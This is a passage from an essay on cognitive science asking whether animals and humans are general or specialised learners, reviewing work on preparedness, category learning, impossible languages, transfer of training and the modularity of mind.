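Words like "constraint" and "contraprepared" can also restate a failure to learn without explaining it. This happens when the only evidence that a rat is contraprepared to link two things is that it fails to link them. The label becomes informative when it predicts something new. Bolles's account, for example, uses how a species defends itself to predict, before training starts, which avoidance tasks it will find hard. Garcia's finding predicts that an animal that chooses food by sight should link illness with appearance more readily than a rat does.

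Seligman had hoped that researchers would map such differences across species and habitats. Ten years later, he considered his article a failure because people often cited it but kept looking for what species had in common. Domjan adds that nobody who started from an animal's natural life would think to compare illness with shock, since one matters for choosing food and the other for escaping predators. The crossed experiment tested general learning theory and was less useful for finding out how animals learn in nature.

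### Learning mechanisms as organs

Gallistel (2000), in *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules*, goes further than Seligman. He argues that an animal has a collection of learning mechanisms, each as specialised for its problem as the eye is for seeing, rather than a general learning process that biology biases.

His main example is a desert ant that searches hot Tunisian sand for dead insects. When it finds one, it heads more or less straight home to a hole a millimetre wide, as much as 50 metres away. Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan caught ants as they turned for home and released them more than half a kilometre away. The ants ran in the direction the nest would have been if they had not been moved, to within a degree or two. They went slightly more than the right distance and then began to search for the nest.

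To do this, an ant has to keep a running total of its movements. It multiplies speed by time to get the distance covered in each short stretch, then adds that distance to the total in the direction it moved. If the total comes to 3 metres east and 4 metres north, the nest is 5 metres away in a straight line, however much the ant wandered. Gallistel regards this as learning, because the ant acquires knowledge of the world, but it doesn't involve rewards, repeated trials or links between a cue and an outcome.

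Honeybees use the sun as a compass, so they have to learn how its direction changes during the day, which depends on the latitude and the season. Fred Dyer and Jeffrey Dickinson raised bees that could forage only in the last four hours of daylight, when the sun covers less than a fifth of its daily course along the horizon. They released the bees on a heavily overcast morning. A returning bee's dance signals the direction of food relative to the sun, so the researchers could calculate where the bees thought the sun was. The bees had never seen a morning sun, but their dances placed it in the east until about noon and then switched abruptly to placing it in the west.

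Gallistel concludes that the bee starts with a built-in function, "east in the morning, west in the afternoon", and adjusts a few numbers to fit what it sees. In learning theory terms, the bee has a very small hypothesis class, so a few afternoons are enough for it to predict the sun's position throughout the day. But it would presumably never learn the path of a sun that rose in the west. Gallistel sees the same design in birds that learn the song of their own species and, following some linguists, in children learning to talk.

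Gallistel then argues that there is no reason to expect a general learning mechanism in addition to these, since no animal has a general organ that does whatever the liver, heart and lungs don't. The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because organs differ in how wide a range of problems they can handle. The human hand, for example, evolved by natural selection, but it can hold a violin bow or a soldering iron as well as a branch. The ant's navigation doesn't show how wide the range is for other mechanisms.

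Gallistel's own account of conditioning illustrates the difficulty. He describes conditioning as a specialised solution to one problem, working out which events in a stream depend on which others, and when. But that problem comes up in finding food, avoiding predators and dealing with rivals, so a mechanism that solved it would be useful almost everywhere. He also allows that learning mechanisms may share elementary operations, such as storing a number and adding to it. Everything a computer does is a combination of such operations. Whether an animal is a general learner may therefore depend on how freely its brain can recombine these operations. Studies of ants and bees solving the problems they naturally face don't test this.

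### Prepared fears in people

Seligman applied his scale to humans in 1971. People often have phobias of snakes, spiders and heights but rarely of hammers or electrical outlets, even though hammers and outlets injure people more often today. He suggested that evolution had prepared people to fear what had threatened their ancestors.

From the mid-1970s, Arne Öhman and his colleagues tested the idea by showing people photographs followed by electric shocks. Some people saw snakes or spiders, and others saw flowers or mushrooms. After the shocks stopped, physical signs of fear persisted for the snakes and spiders but faded quickly for the flowers and mushrooms. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka found a similar difference in rhesus monkeys that had never encountered a snake. The monkeys watched videotapes of other monkeys reacting with the same apparent fear to either a toy snake or artificial flowers.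 They learned to fear the snake but not the flowers.

Richard McNally reviewed the human research in 2016 and found mixed support. Researchers had not consistently replicated the finding that fears of snakes and spiders last longer than other fears. More reliably, people were better at telling which pictures came with a shock when the pictures showed things like snakes. Graham Davey had suggested in 1995 that people expect harm from snakes because of what they already know and what their culture tells them. That explanation doesn't apply to newborn rats, which have no culture, but it is hard to rule out for adult humans.

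The comparison of snakes with flowers also used shock as its only outcome, so snakes might just be more striking than flowers in general. Even if the preparedness account is right, the people in these experiments did learn to react to flowers and mushrooms, and lost the reaction when it no longer served a purpose. An inherited readiness to fear snakes may shape which phobias people have, but it is poor evidence that there are links people can't learn.

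### How animals find long sequences

Much useful behaviour takes several steps, and finding the right sequence by blind search becomes hopeless as the number of steps grows. In their 2023 book *The Human Evolutionary Transition*, Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind review experiments on animals going back to the early 1900s. They argue that associative learning can explain all the sequences that animals learn, provided that inherited biases and a favourable environment support it.

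The main process is chaining, in which an animal learns a sequence from the end backwards. In their review of the book, Planer and Tennie describe a chimpanzee that finds a termite mound already open. It eats the termites and comes to value the sight of an opening. That sight can then reward whatever the chimpanzee does to make an opening, such as breaking into a damp part of a mound. Each new step requires only a short search because its reward comes immediately, not at the end of the whole sequence.

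This works only if the animal can start near the end. Enquist and colleagues call such a starting point a favourable entry pattern. It also helps if mistakes do no lasting damage. For example, pushing a stick clumsily into the mound doesn't close the opening. Other animals can supply the right conditions, as when adult meerkats give pups stingless scorpions to practise on. Inherited biases narrow the search further by making an animal more likely to try certain actions or to value certain sights.

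The theory gives a different reason from Gallistel's for thinking that animals are narrow learners. Even if the basic mechanism were the same for every task, an animal would learn only the sequences that its biases or surroundings guided it toward. It would not learn an arbitrary ten-step sequence that gave no sign of progress along the way. But a good trainer can provide the missing steps, which may be why the Brelands could teach so many unnatural tricks. Animals may therefore be able to learn more than they do in the wild.

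Enquist and his co-authors think that only humans get beyond this by thinking. Their notion of thinking includes gathering causal information that has no immediate use and recombining it. This requires a mental model of some part of the world, which takes a lot of effort to build and keep up to date, and an inaccurate model can lead to harmful mistakes. For most animals, they argue, associative learning worked better overall. They attribute the human exception to modest inherited improvements in sequence memory and mental flexibility that weren't specific to any kind of task. Long childhoods and other people's knowledge then let humans acquire skills that nobody could have discovered alone, including thinking skills. Apes raised among humans don't acquire the full range of human abilities, so some inherited difference must be necessary.

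Planer and Tennie admire the book but think it underestimates some animals. Enquist and his co-authors hold that the human ability to imitate is itself a product of culture. Yet some birds, without training or human culture, copy sequences of sounds they would not otherwise have produced. One study that Planer and Tennie cite, by Timothy Gardner and colleagues (2005), is especially relevant to how far inheritance limits learning. Young canaries that had never heard normal canary song accurately imitated artificial songs that broke its rules. As they matured, they rearranged what they had learned into typical canary phrases. Like the Brelands' pigs, they could learn something foreign to their species but did not keep doing it.

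Their other main example is baboon social life. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played recorded calls to wild baboons and found that the baboons reacted differently to the sounds of a quarrel within a family and a quarrel between families, even when the sequence of calls was new to them. To do that, a baboon has to combine knowledge of who is related to whom with knowledge of who outranks whom, and revise both as relationships change. This looks like the sort of mental model that Enquist and his co-authors attribute only to humans.

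An associative theorist could answer that a baboon has only learned to link "a threat from a dominant animal" with "an attack". Planer and Tennie reply that whether a baboon takes a call as a threat to itself can depend on its recent dealings with the caller or the caller's relatives. If so, the difficult part is recognizing the threat, which the baboon must do before it can form the link, and the theory doesn't explain how it does this. This objection weakens the claim that only humans think, but it doesn't show that baboons are general learners, because a baboon might be able to build a detailed model of its companions and of very little else.

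Planer and Tennie also question the timing. Many researchers believe that human ancestors began sharing childcare around the time of *Homo erectus*, which would have provided the long, protected childhoods that the theory requires. But we have little clear evidence of culture accumulating over generations until about 800,000 years ago, perhaps a million years after shared care began. Stone tools may be a misleading guide, since customs and wooden objects seldom leave traces. If the gap is real, however, long childhoods and attentive carers were not enough to produce the breadth of human learning.

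## Testing which rules and skills people can learn

Rats find some associations far harder to learn than others that can be described just as briefly. To find out whether people have similar limits, psychologists invent rules and skills that our ancestors could not have needed and see who learns them.

### Six types of category

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three yes/no features, such as size, shape and shading, so they correspond to the eight kinds of papaya. Of the 256 possible rules for papayas, 70 make exactly four kinds tasty. Many of these are the same rule with the features swapped or reversed, such as "tasty if soft" and "tasty if not orange". If we ignore those differences, six types of rule are left.

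| Type | Example: a papaya is tasty if | Rules of this type | Length of Feldman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | it is soft | 6 | 1 |
| II | it is soft or fragrant, but not both | 6 | 4 |
| III | it is fragrant and hard, or odourless and green | 24 | 6 |
| IV | it has at most one of the features orange, soft and fragrant | 8 | 6 |
| V | it is green, except that soft, fragrant ones must be orange | 24 | 6 |
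| VI | it has an odd number of the features orange, soft and fragrant | 2 | 10 |

Adults learned type I fastest and type VI slowest. Type II came second, and the other three were about equally hard.

Under the type I rule, a learner only has to notice whether a papaya is soft. For each tasty papaya, three others differ from it in just one feature, and two of those three are also tasty, so judging a new papaya by its resemblance to familiar ones works fairly well. The type VI rule is a parity rule with three features. Changing any one feature reverses the answer, so all three papayas that differ from a tasty one in a single feature taste bad. Half of the soft papayas are tasty, and so are half of those that are both soft and fragrant, so knowing only one or two features doesn't help a learner predict the taste. People can still learn this rule because they can memorize eight answers.

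In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) proposed that a rule's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest formula. He allowed only "and", "or" and "not", and measured length by counting every mention of a feature. "Soft" has one mention, while "soft and not fragrant, or fragrant and not soft" has four. The lengths he calculated for the six types match their order of difficulty.

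He then tested 41 types of rule with three or four features. People saw imaginary amoebas sorted into examples and non-examples on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then had to classify each amoeba from memory. They made more mistakes when the formula was longer, and fewer when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. The two effects explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

Feldman concluded that the difficulty of learning a rule reflects its mathematical complexity rather than a peculiarly human bias. If he is right, people favour short rules whatever their subject, which would make people broad learners in a structured world. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it extends beyond this restricted kind of rule.

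Some of Feldman's formulas were also not the shortest possible. He gave type III a length of six, but features appear only four times in the table's version, the same as for type II. In *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Vigo (2006) shortened the formulas more systematically and reported that the corrected lengths do not predict the order of difficulty.

The lengths also depend on which words the formulas may use. If "either but not both" counted as a basic word, type II would need two mentions of a feature and type VI only three, so type VI would be shorter than type III. This is Goodman's problem with "grue" again, because a rule's length depends on the language it is written in. People seem able to change that language with experience. In one experiment, two groups learned different series of rules, and one group's rules were short only in a language that included "either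 but not both". The experimenters concluded that, within a single experiment, people can change the basic terms they use to identify rules. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2010), in *Beyond Boolean logic*, also found that people can learn rules about sets of objects that simple Boolean logic can't express.

The order of difficulty also varies with the learner, the features and the instructions. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014) note in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* that type II comes second only for adults looking at easily separated features, such as size and shape. When the objects are colours differing in brightness, saturation and hue, adults find type II harder than types III, IV and V. Four rhesus monkeys also found type II harder than those three types, and children aged three, five and eight found it harder than types III and IV. Kurtz and other colleagues had earlier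 found that even with easily separated features, adults learn type II no faster than types III to V unless the instructions encourage them to look for rules or attend to particular features.

Pape and his co-authors explain both orders by adding up the uncertainty that remains when the learner knows none, one, two or all of the features. Under the type II rule in the table, half of all papayas are tasty, so a learner who knows nothing about a papaya has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing one feature doesn't reduce it. Knowing both softness and scent removes it, but any other pair of features leaves it at one bit. A learner who can pick out the most useful features therefore has a total of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits, while one who can't has an average total of 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 2.67 bits. For type IV, the total is 2.31 bits either way. So type II is easier than type IV for the first learner and harder for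 the second.

If this is right, growing up or getting a hint can change which rules a person finds easy, so biology doesn't permanently fix the order. Some short rules remain very hard, however. *What does a dimension that predicts nothing do to human classification learning?* describes an experiment that added an irrelevant feature with four possible values, which raised the number of objects from 8 to 32. People still learned type I quickly, but most struggled to make any progress on types IV and VI, even with extended training. The extra objects made the answers much harder to memorize, so people may have relied on memory in the original experiments. A computer that looks for parity rules would find the type VI rule from a few examples.

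A category with many features can be easy to learn if the features go together. Kloos and Sloutsky (2008) contrast adults' difficulty learning artificial rules with an experiment on babies three to four months old, who showed signs of distinguishing new cats from dogs after only six trials with pictures of cats. Cats have far more features than Shepard's objects, but an animal with whiskers usually has fur and pointed ears too, so a learner who misses one clue can use another. People are evidently much better prepared to learn categories of this kind than parity rules, and such categories are also much more common.

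### Functions passed from learner to learner

Psychologists tested which rules linking one quantity to another come naturally to people by passing such rules along chains of students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a horizontal bar, guessed the height of a matching vertical bar, and then saw the correct height. After 50 such trials, the student guessed heights without feedback for 50 widths, half of them new. These guesses became the next student's training examples, although the students didn't know it.

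Each of the 32 chains had nine students. Eight chains began with heights that rose in a straight line as the width increased, eight with heights that fell in a straight line, eight with a U-shaped curve, and eight with random pairings of width and height. Twenty-eight chains settled on a rising straight line, usually within a few students. Three settled on a falling line, and one never settled.

A calculation with idealised learners shows how the rule at the start of a chain can stop affecting which rules later learners pick. Suppose every learner initially gives rule A a probability of 80 percent and rule B a probability of 20 percent. Each learner sees one example from the previous learner, and the example points to the previous learner's rule 90 percent of the time. The learner updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, and then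 picks A or B at random with the updated probabilities.

If the first learner holds B, the second has a 63 percent chance of holding it and the third a 43 percent chance. By the eleventh learner, the chance has fallen to 20 percent, which is the probability every learner gave B before seeing any evidence. A chain that starts with A also settles at a 20 percent chance of B. In the long run, the chance that a learner holds A or B depends only on the learners' bias. Real people may not follow Bayes's rule or choose in this way, and either difference can change the outcome.

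Although the chains drifted towards rising lines, people could also learn falling ones. All eight chains that started with a falling line passed it on for at least one generation. Still, the drift shows how a mild bias in individuals can have a large effect on a culture. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*, behaviour that passes from learner to learner evolves in response to their biases, and researchers have used similar chains to study miniature languages and birdsong. This strengthens the objection that people look general because human skills suit humans, since generations of learners may have reshaped those skills to fit themselves.

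The bias may reflect the problems people meet. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, used a language model to generate about 10,000 realistic prediction problems, such as estimating weight from calories eaten. About 75 percent of the relations were straight lines, mostly rising, and only 6 percent were periodic. The researchers then trained a neural network to learn new problems like these from examples. Like people, it learned rising lines better than falling ones and had particular trouble with periodic relations.

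Experience with ordinary problems can give a general-purpose network a human-like bias. People could have acquired this bias the same way, or evolution could have adapted their brains to the same problems. The language model had learned from human writing, so the problems it generated may partly reflect human habits of thought. Jagadish and his colleagues addressed this by comparing the problems with real datasets.

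### Invented languages

No known human language has a rule that places one word at a fixed distance from another, such as exactly three words later. Noam Chomsky and many other linguists attribute such gaps to an inherited capacity for language that allows only certain grammars. On their view, people should either fail to learn an invented language with such rules or have to learn it differently from natural languages.

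Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993), in *Learning the impossible*, tested this with Christopher, a man with a remarkable talent for learning and translating languages. He lived in an institution because he could not look after himself (Smith and Tsimpli, 1991, *Linguistic modularity?*). The researchers invented a language, Epun, which included constructions they believed no human language could have.

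Beauman (2016) reproduces some of these constructions. Epun had no word or ending for "not". A speaker negated a sentence by putting the verb before the subject. In the past tense, the speaker moved the object to the front and marked the tense with a prefix. With English words and without the prefix, "dog bites man" would have its usual meaning, and "bites dog man" would mean that the dog doesn't bite the man. "Man dog bites" would mean that the dog bit the man, and "man bites dog" would mean that the dog didn't bite the man.

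The researchers expected Christopher to fail at such constructions and a comparison group of undergraduates to work them out using general intelligence. Smith and Tsimpli wrote in *Times Higher Education* that the results generally matched these expectations. But the students, like Christopher, failed to find a rule that required counting words, in which a speaker emphasised a sentence by adding an ending to its third word.

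Smith and Tsimpli regard the results as support for Chomsky's theory, but the students may have failed because the languages they already knew had taught them a strong bias about where to look for rules. Anyone who can count to three can add an ending to the third word once they know the rule. The students had trouble discovering it from examples, perhaps because they never thought of counting words.

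Christopher's case also shows that a person can sometimes learn a skill in an unusual way. *Language against the odds (2002)* describes an attempt to teach him British Sign Language, which requires the hand-eye coordination and spatial thinking that he found difficult. He gained a working knowledge of it through what the researchers call circumvention, adaptation and invention.

A brain-imaging experiment led by Mariacristina Musso gives some evidence that people learn impossible rules differently. *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (Moro, 2003) explains that native German speakers learned some real rules of Italian or Japanese and some "unreal" rules made by altering those languages. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain long associated with grammar, increased as people learned the real rules but not the unreal ones. Since people learned both kinds, the result is evidence about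 how they learn such rules and doesn't show a limit on what they can learn.

Language models offer a comparison because they start without an inherited grammar. Chomsky has argued that we can learn nothing about human language from them, since they learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as possible ones. In 2024, Julie Kallini and her colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on altered versions of English. Some versions had shuffled or partly reversed word order. Another required counting, because it placed the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions, although the counting rule gave them only mild difficulty.

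Later studies complicated this result. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), by Imry Ziv and colleagues, tested more languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. The same year, Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested 12 languages and found that the model mostly, but not perfectly, distinguished real languages from impossible ones. Tim Hunter objected that Kallini's team had not compared the counting rule with one based on phrases, the comparison that matters to linguists. If models do share some human preferences, those preferences need not come from an inherited grammar, but the evidence is too mixed to show that models share them.

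### Practice in one skill and performance in another

If practice strengthened a general ability to learn, people who mastered one skill should find unrelated skills easier to learn. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect of learning one task on performance in another. William James tested for transfer on himself and reported in 1890 that memorizing *Paradise Lost* had not made him better at memorizing French poetry.

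In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. People improved much less on these than on the rectangles they had practised with. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

Chess players show how specific a skill can be. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, all three did poorly and the master lost his advantage, which had come from knowing what chess positions look like rather than from a better memory in general. Later studies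 found that strong players do slightly better even with random positions, perhaps because these contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

In 1980, Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon described a student with an ordinary memory who spent more than 230 hours practising the recall of random digits. He started at seven digits and reached 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times, such as 3492 as a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers switched to letters, he could recall only about six.

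These results suggest that individual skills are narrow, but not that people can learn only a narrow range of them. Writing a French dictionary in Turing's notebook wouldn't help it hold a Japanese one, but either would fit. The student became very good at a task with no apparent use on the savannah, which is evidence that humans are general learners by the practical standard. The failure to transfer is evidence against a different idea, that people have a general mental ability that any kind of exercise strengthens.

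Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have looked for such strengthening in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They measured far transfer, which is improvement in skills that have little in common with the training. Their measure was the effect size, the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. An effect size of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

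Sala and Gobet found in 2016 that chess lessons had an overall effect of 0.34 on school and cognitive skills. In 2017, they found an effect of 0.16 for music lessons. They also found that year that training children's working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, had an effect of 0.46 on similar memory tasks but only 0.12 on less related skills.

Most of the chess studies compared lessons with ordinary schooling, so the excitement of a new activity may explain part of the effect. Far transfer tends to shrink towards zero when the comparison group also does something new. In 2019, Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training and concluded that far transfer was zero after correcting for placebo effects and the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished.

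Teaching a general principle can work better than exercising a general ability. In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett briefly taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. People then reasoned better about everyday problems, including ones on subjects that the lesson's examples hadn't covered. This result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's account if a shared principle counts as a common element.

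### General intelligence and schooling

Although skills transfer poorly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904, and psychologists have since found it in hundreds of datasets. He proposed a general factor, g, to account for the correlations between tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and other abilities. In a typical set of tests, g accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation between people.

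The general factor, g, doesn't show that people have a single general learning mechanism. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can also arise from many separate mechanisms. Suppose the mind has 100 equally important, unrelated mechanisms, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 mechanisms, half of those that each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Every test will correlate with every other, although no mechanism is general. Differences in health or nutrition that affect many mechanisms at once could also produce a general factor.

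People notice repetition in many settings, as in the made-up word "dubaba", which repeats its last syllable. Endress (2019), in *Duplications and domain-generality*, suggests that evolution copied the same simple mechanism into many parts of the mind, rather than producing a single general ability. Even within language, people can detect repetition for only some classes of items. Endress argues that for mechanisms like this, performance in one area is only weakly related to performance in another.

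Christopher's talent for languages far exceeded his other abilities, which shows that the two don't always go together. Smith and Tsimpli conclude that giving anyone a single IQ is silly. But Christopher is an extreme exception, and one person can't refute a correlation across a population.

Whatever its cause, g describes differences *between* people. If nobody can do a task, everyone gets the same score, so the task can't correlate with anything. A species could therefore have a strong g and still be unable to learn most kinds of short rule. It could also have no g and be a very general learner, if everyone learned every short rule at the same speed.

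Schooling provides better evidence that learning can have broad benefits. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised IQ by about one to five points. Some of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age, so their results are less likely to be explained by cleverer children staying at school longer. School teaches many subjects over many years, so it can have broad benefits even though short courses in chess or memory failed to produce them.

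It is less clear what schooling improves. In 2015, Ritchie and other colleagues studied Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a range of tests around age 70. The scores best fitted the idea that education had improved several specific skills but had not raised general intelligence (g).

Most people learn to read at school, which makes the effects of literacy and schooling hard to separate. In the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated them by working with the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom had learned the local Vai script outside school. Vai readers did better at tasks that resembled their uses of the script, but literacy alone did not broadly improve reasoning. Even so, nearly everyone can learn to read and write with teaching, although writing was invented far too recently for evolution to have prepared people for it specifically.

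### Inability, slow learning and poor teaching

Most experiments with artificial rules last an hour or two, which may be too short to distinguish a slow learner from one who will never succeed. Suppose a learner starts by guessing correctly half the time, and each trial closes 0.01 percent of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy. After 500 trials, she still seems to be guessing, because she is right only about 52 percent of the time. But she will reach 95 percent after about 23,000 trials, which take 32 hours at one trial every five seconds. That is far less than the digit student's 230 hours. Real progress may look quite different, since people often discover rules suddenly, but an hour of failure is still poor evidence of what someone could do after a month.

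How easily people learn a category also depends on the task they are given. In *Making Probabilistic Relational Categories Learnable*, Jung and Hummel studied categories based on relations between objects, in which no single relation is present in every example. A leading theory predicted that people would find these categories extremely difficult to learn. People learned them much more easily when asked to choose the "winning" object in each picture instead of naming the picture's category.

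The order of examples can also affect learning. *Initial Training With Difficult Items Facilitates Information Integration* compares training in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. Starting with the hard examples helped when people had to combine several kinds of information but not when they had to find a simple rule. Training in the wrong order can therefore make a learnable task look harder than it is.

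Sometimes people already know what they need but don't think to use it. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10 percent of people found it unaided. When people first read a story about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress along several roads, about 30 percent did. With a hint that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75 percent. A test without the hint would have greatly underestimated what people could do with the story.

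To show that people can't learn a rule, an experimenter needs to exclude several other explanations. The examples must contain enough information to identify the rule, which is easiest to show if another learner succeeds with them. People must have had long practice and more than one kind of teaching. It also helps to tell them the rule and see whether they can apply it. With 20 features, the odd-number rule covers about a million objects, so nobody could memorize the answers. But anyone who knows the rule can count the features and check whether the total is odd. A person who fails to find this rule from examples has trouble searching for it, and teaching can overcome that.

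Such tests may show that some apparent limits aren't real. Chollet's example of a task beyond people was packing boxes in four dimensions. In 2008, Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano had people practise moving through a computer-generated maze with four spatial dimensions. After long practice, they could follow a winding corridor to its end and point accurately back towards the start, which was out of sight. They had learned to navigate a kind of space that none of their ancestors had encountered, though finding the way through a maze is a different task from packing boxes.

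## Whether the brain is one broad learning system or many special ones

People have found their way around a four-dimensional maze, although human brains evolved in a three-dimensional world. The brain may have a broad learning system that adapts to whatever regularities it encounters. Or it may consist of modules, mental mechanisms that are each specialised for one kind of problem, and practice in the maze may have extended a module for ordinary space. On the second view, people can learn new things only as far as mechanisms for old problems can be extended.

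### Why a purely general mind might not survive

The best-known argument for modules comes from Cosmides and Tooby (1994), two founders of evolutionary psychology. In *Origins of domain specificity*, they argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved, because it would not have kept our ancestors alive. They give three reasons.

The first is that a creature learning by trial and error must know what counts as an error, and this differs from one part of life to another. Avoiding relatives is a good policy for choosing a mate but a bad one for deciding whom to help, and no single observable sign of success covers both cases.

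The second reason is that some important facts don't show up within a lifetime. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a tendency to help relatives spreads only if C < r × B. C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose a woman would lose 3 by helping her brother and he would gain 4. Natural selection works against her helping, because 3 is more than half of 4. But their mother is equally related to both, so selection favours a mother who encourages the help, because 4 is more than 3. It also favours a brother who asks for help, because his gain of 4 is more than half of his sister's loss, which is 1.5. A girl who learned from her family how much to help would therefore help more than selection favours.

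The third reason is combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possible courses of action with each successive choice. Cosmides and Tooby claim that a truly general system must evaluate every alternative it can define and so could never act in time.

They also argue that specialists outperform generalists. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The right response to a leopard is to climb a tree, while the right response to a snake is to stand up and search the grass, so a single alarm would serve them badly. This is a good reason to expect specialists for old and important problems, but a weaker one for new problems, where no specialist exists.

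Cosmides and Tooby allow that some general mechanisms may exist among the special ones. They also accept that people can play chess and do college statistics, but they call performance on such tasks "generally poor and uneven" and attribute it to a mixture of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. So their main claim is about what the mind evolved to do, not how much else it can learn.

### Bias without modules

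The third reason is weaker than it looks, because a general learner doesn't have to consider every alternative. A computer can use algebra to pick out one parity rule from 2^100 without checking each one. It needs a bias to do this, but the bias concerns the form of the rule, not a particular subject such as snakes or relatives. Combinatorial explosion defeats a learner with no bias, which the no-free-lunch theorems had already ruled out, but not a learner with a bias that suits many subjects.

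The first two reasons are harder to answer, since a preference for simple rules would not lead a creature to avoid mating with its siblings. But inherited *knowledge* could produce that behavior without an inherited mechanism for each problem. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) calls this the Library Model. On this model, people inherit bodies of information about particular subjects, such as physical objects, number or language, and general mechanisms use that information. Samuels argues that the main evolutionary arguments for a mind made of modules support the Library Model equally well.

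The papaya-eater shows that a learner can have a general method and still learn only a narrow range of things. She starts with six rules and drops each one that a tasting contradicts. The same method would work for mushrooms or chess openings, but she would need different rules. If she inherited only this one set, she is a narrow learner, unless she can create new sets, in which case she may become a broad one.

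Samuels also points out that "module" can mean either a separate piece of hardware, like a pocket calculator, or a special program, like a word processor that shares a computer with a game of Tetris. Separate hardware for a problem implies a special program for it, but a special program can run on shared hardware. This distinction matters for evidence from brain scans and surgery, which mostly concerns hardware.

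The philosopher Jerry Fodor had made modules famous in 1983, but he confined them to perception, language and the control of action. He thought that reasoning could not be modular because anything a person knows may turn out to matter to anything else. A detective may need to know about tides, train timetables and jealousy to solve one murder. Fodor answered Cosmides and Tooby in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). If experience provides too little evidence to teach people something, he argued, they must inherit some information, but they need not have a dedicated mechanism to handle it.

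Fodor also argued that a specialised module needs something more general to select its inputs. If people have a module for detecting cheats in social exchanges, something must first examine situations of every kind to recognise which ones are social exchanges. In 2005, H. Clark Barrett suggested that every module could instead have access to the same information and respond only to what fits it, as an enzyme bumps into many molecules and binds to few. That would work when a simple cue marks the right cases, but it is less convincing for social exchange, where a nod or a long-standing habit can amount to a deal.

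Fodor thought that nobody knew how a general system finds the relevant facts in time. Sperber (2001), who calls his own thesis "extremist" in *In defense of massive modularity*, takes Fodor's new arguments as a point in favour of modules. If a single general system can't find what is relevant, perhaps the mind doesn't rely on one. But a failure to explain how general reasoning works is poor evidence that people don't do it, especially since detectives use it to solve murders.

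Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that people could not have evolved as purely general problem-solvers. They think inherited motives supply most of what such a problem-solver would lack. Hunger gives a child a problem and fades once the problem is solved, but it doesn't determine the solution. The child can cry for its mother, copy a sibling, find food by chance or make a plan. Any mechanism that leads to food will do, so natural selection can favour a very flexible one.

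This answers the first reason well, since hunger, lust and affection each define their own kind of failure. It also helps answer the second, because a woman who feels more affection for close relatives doesn't need to work out Hamilton's rule. It only partly answers the third. If food comes at the end of ten unfamiliar steps with no sign of progress, a hungry animal has a reason to search but no better idea of where to look.

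Cosmides and Tooby hold that only conditions that recur over many generations can shape an adaptation, which seems to rule out an adaptation for novelty. Chiappe and MacDonald reply that our ancestors faced a rapidly changing world, so novelty was, in effect, a recurring condition. Pollen records from Europe show forest and cold steppe replacing each other repeatedly over the past million years, and some changes between glacial and warm conditions took only decades.

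As an example of an animal dealing with novelty, they describe an experiment in which Bernd Heinrich hung meat on a long string for ravens. To reach it, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold the loop with a foot, and repeat. Some ravens did this soon after they first saw the meat, apparently without gradual trial and error. Heinrich thought they had worked out the sequence in their heads. But each pull brings the meat visibly closer, and that kind of hint makes a long sequence easy to find. In 2010, Alex Taylor and his colleagues restricted New Caledonian crows' view of the approaching food, and the birds did much worse.

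The number of modules in a mind is also a poor guide to how much it can learn. A mind that can combine any three of its 1,000 modules has about 166 million combinations, while a mind with one mechanism and a very strong bias may have only a few rules.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

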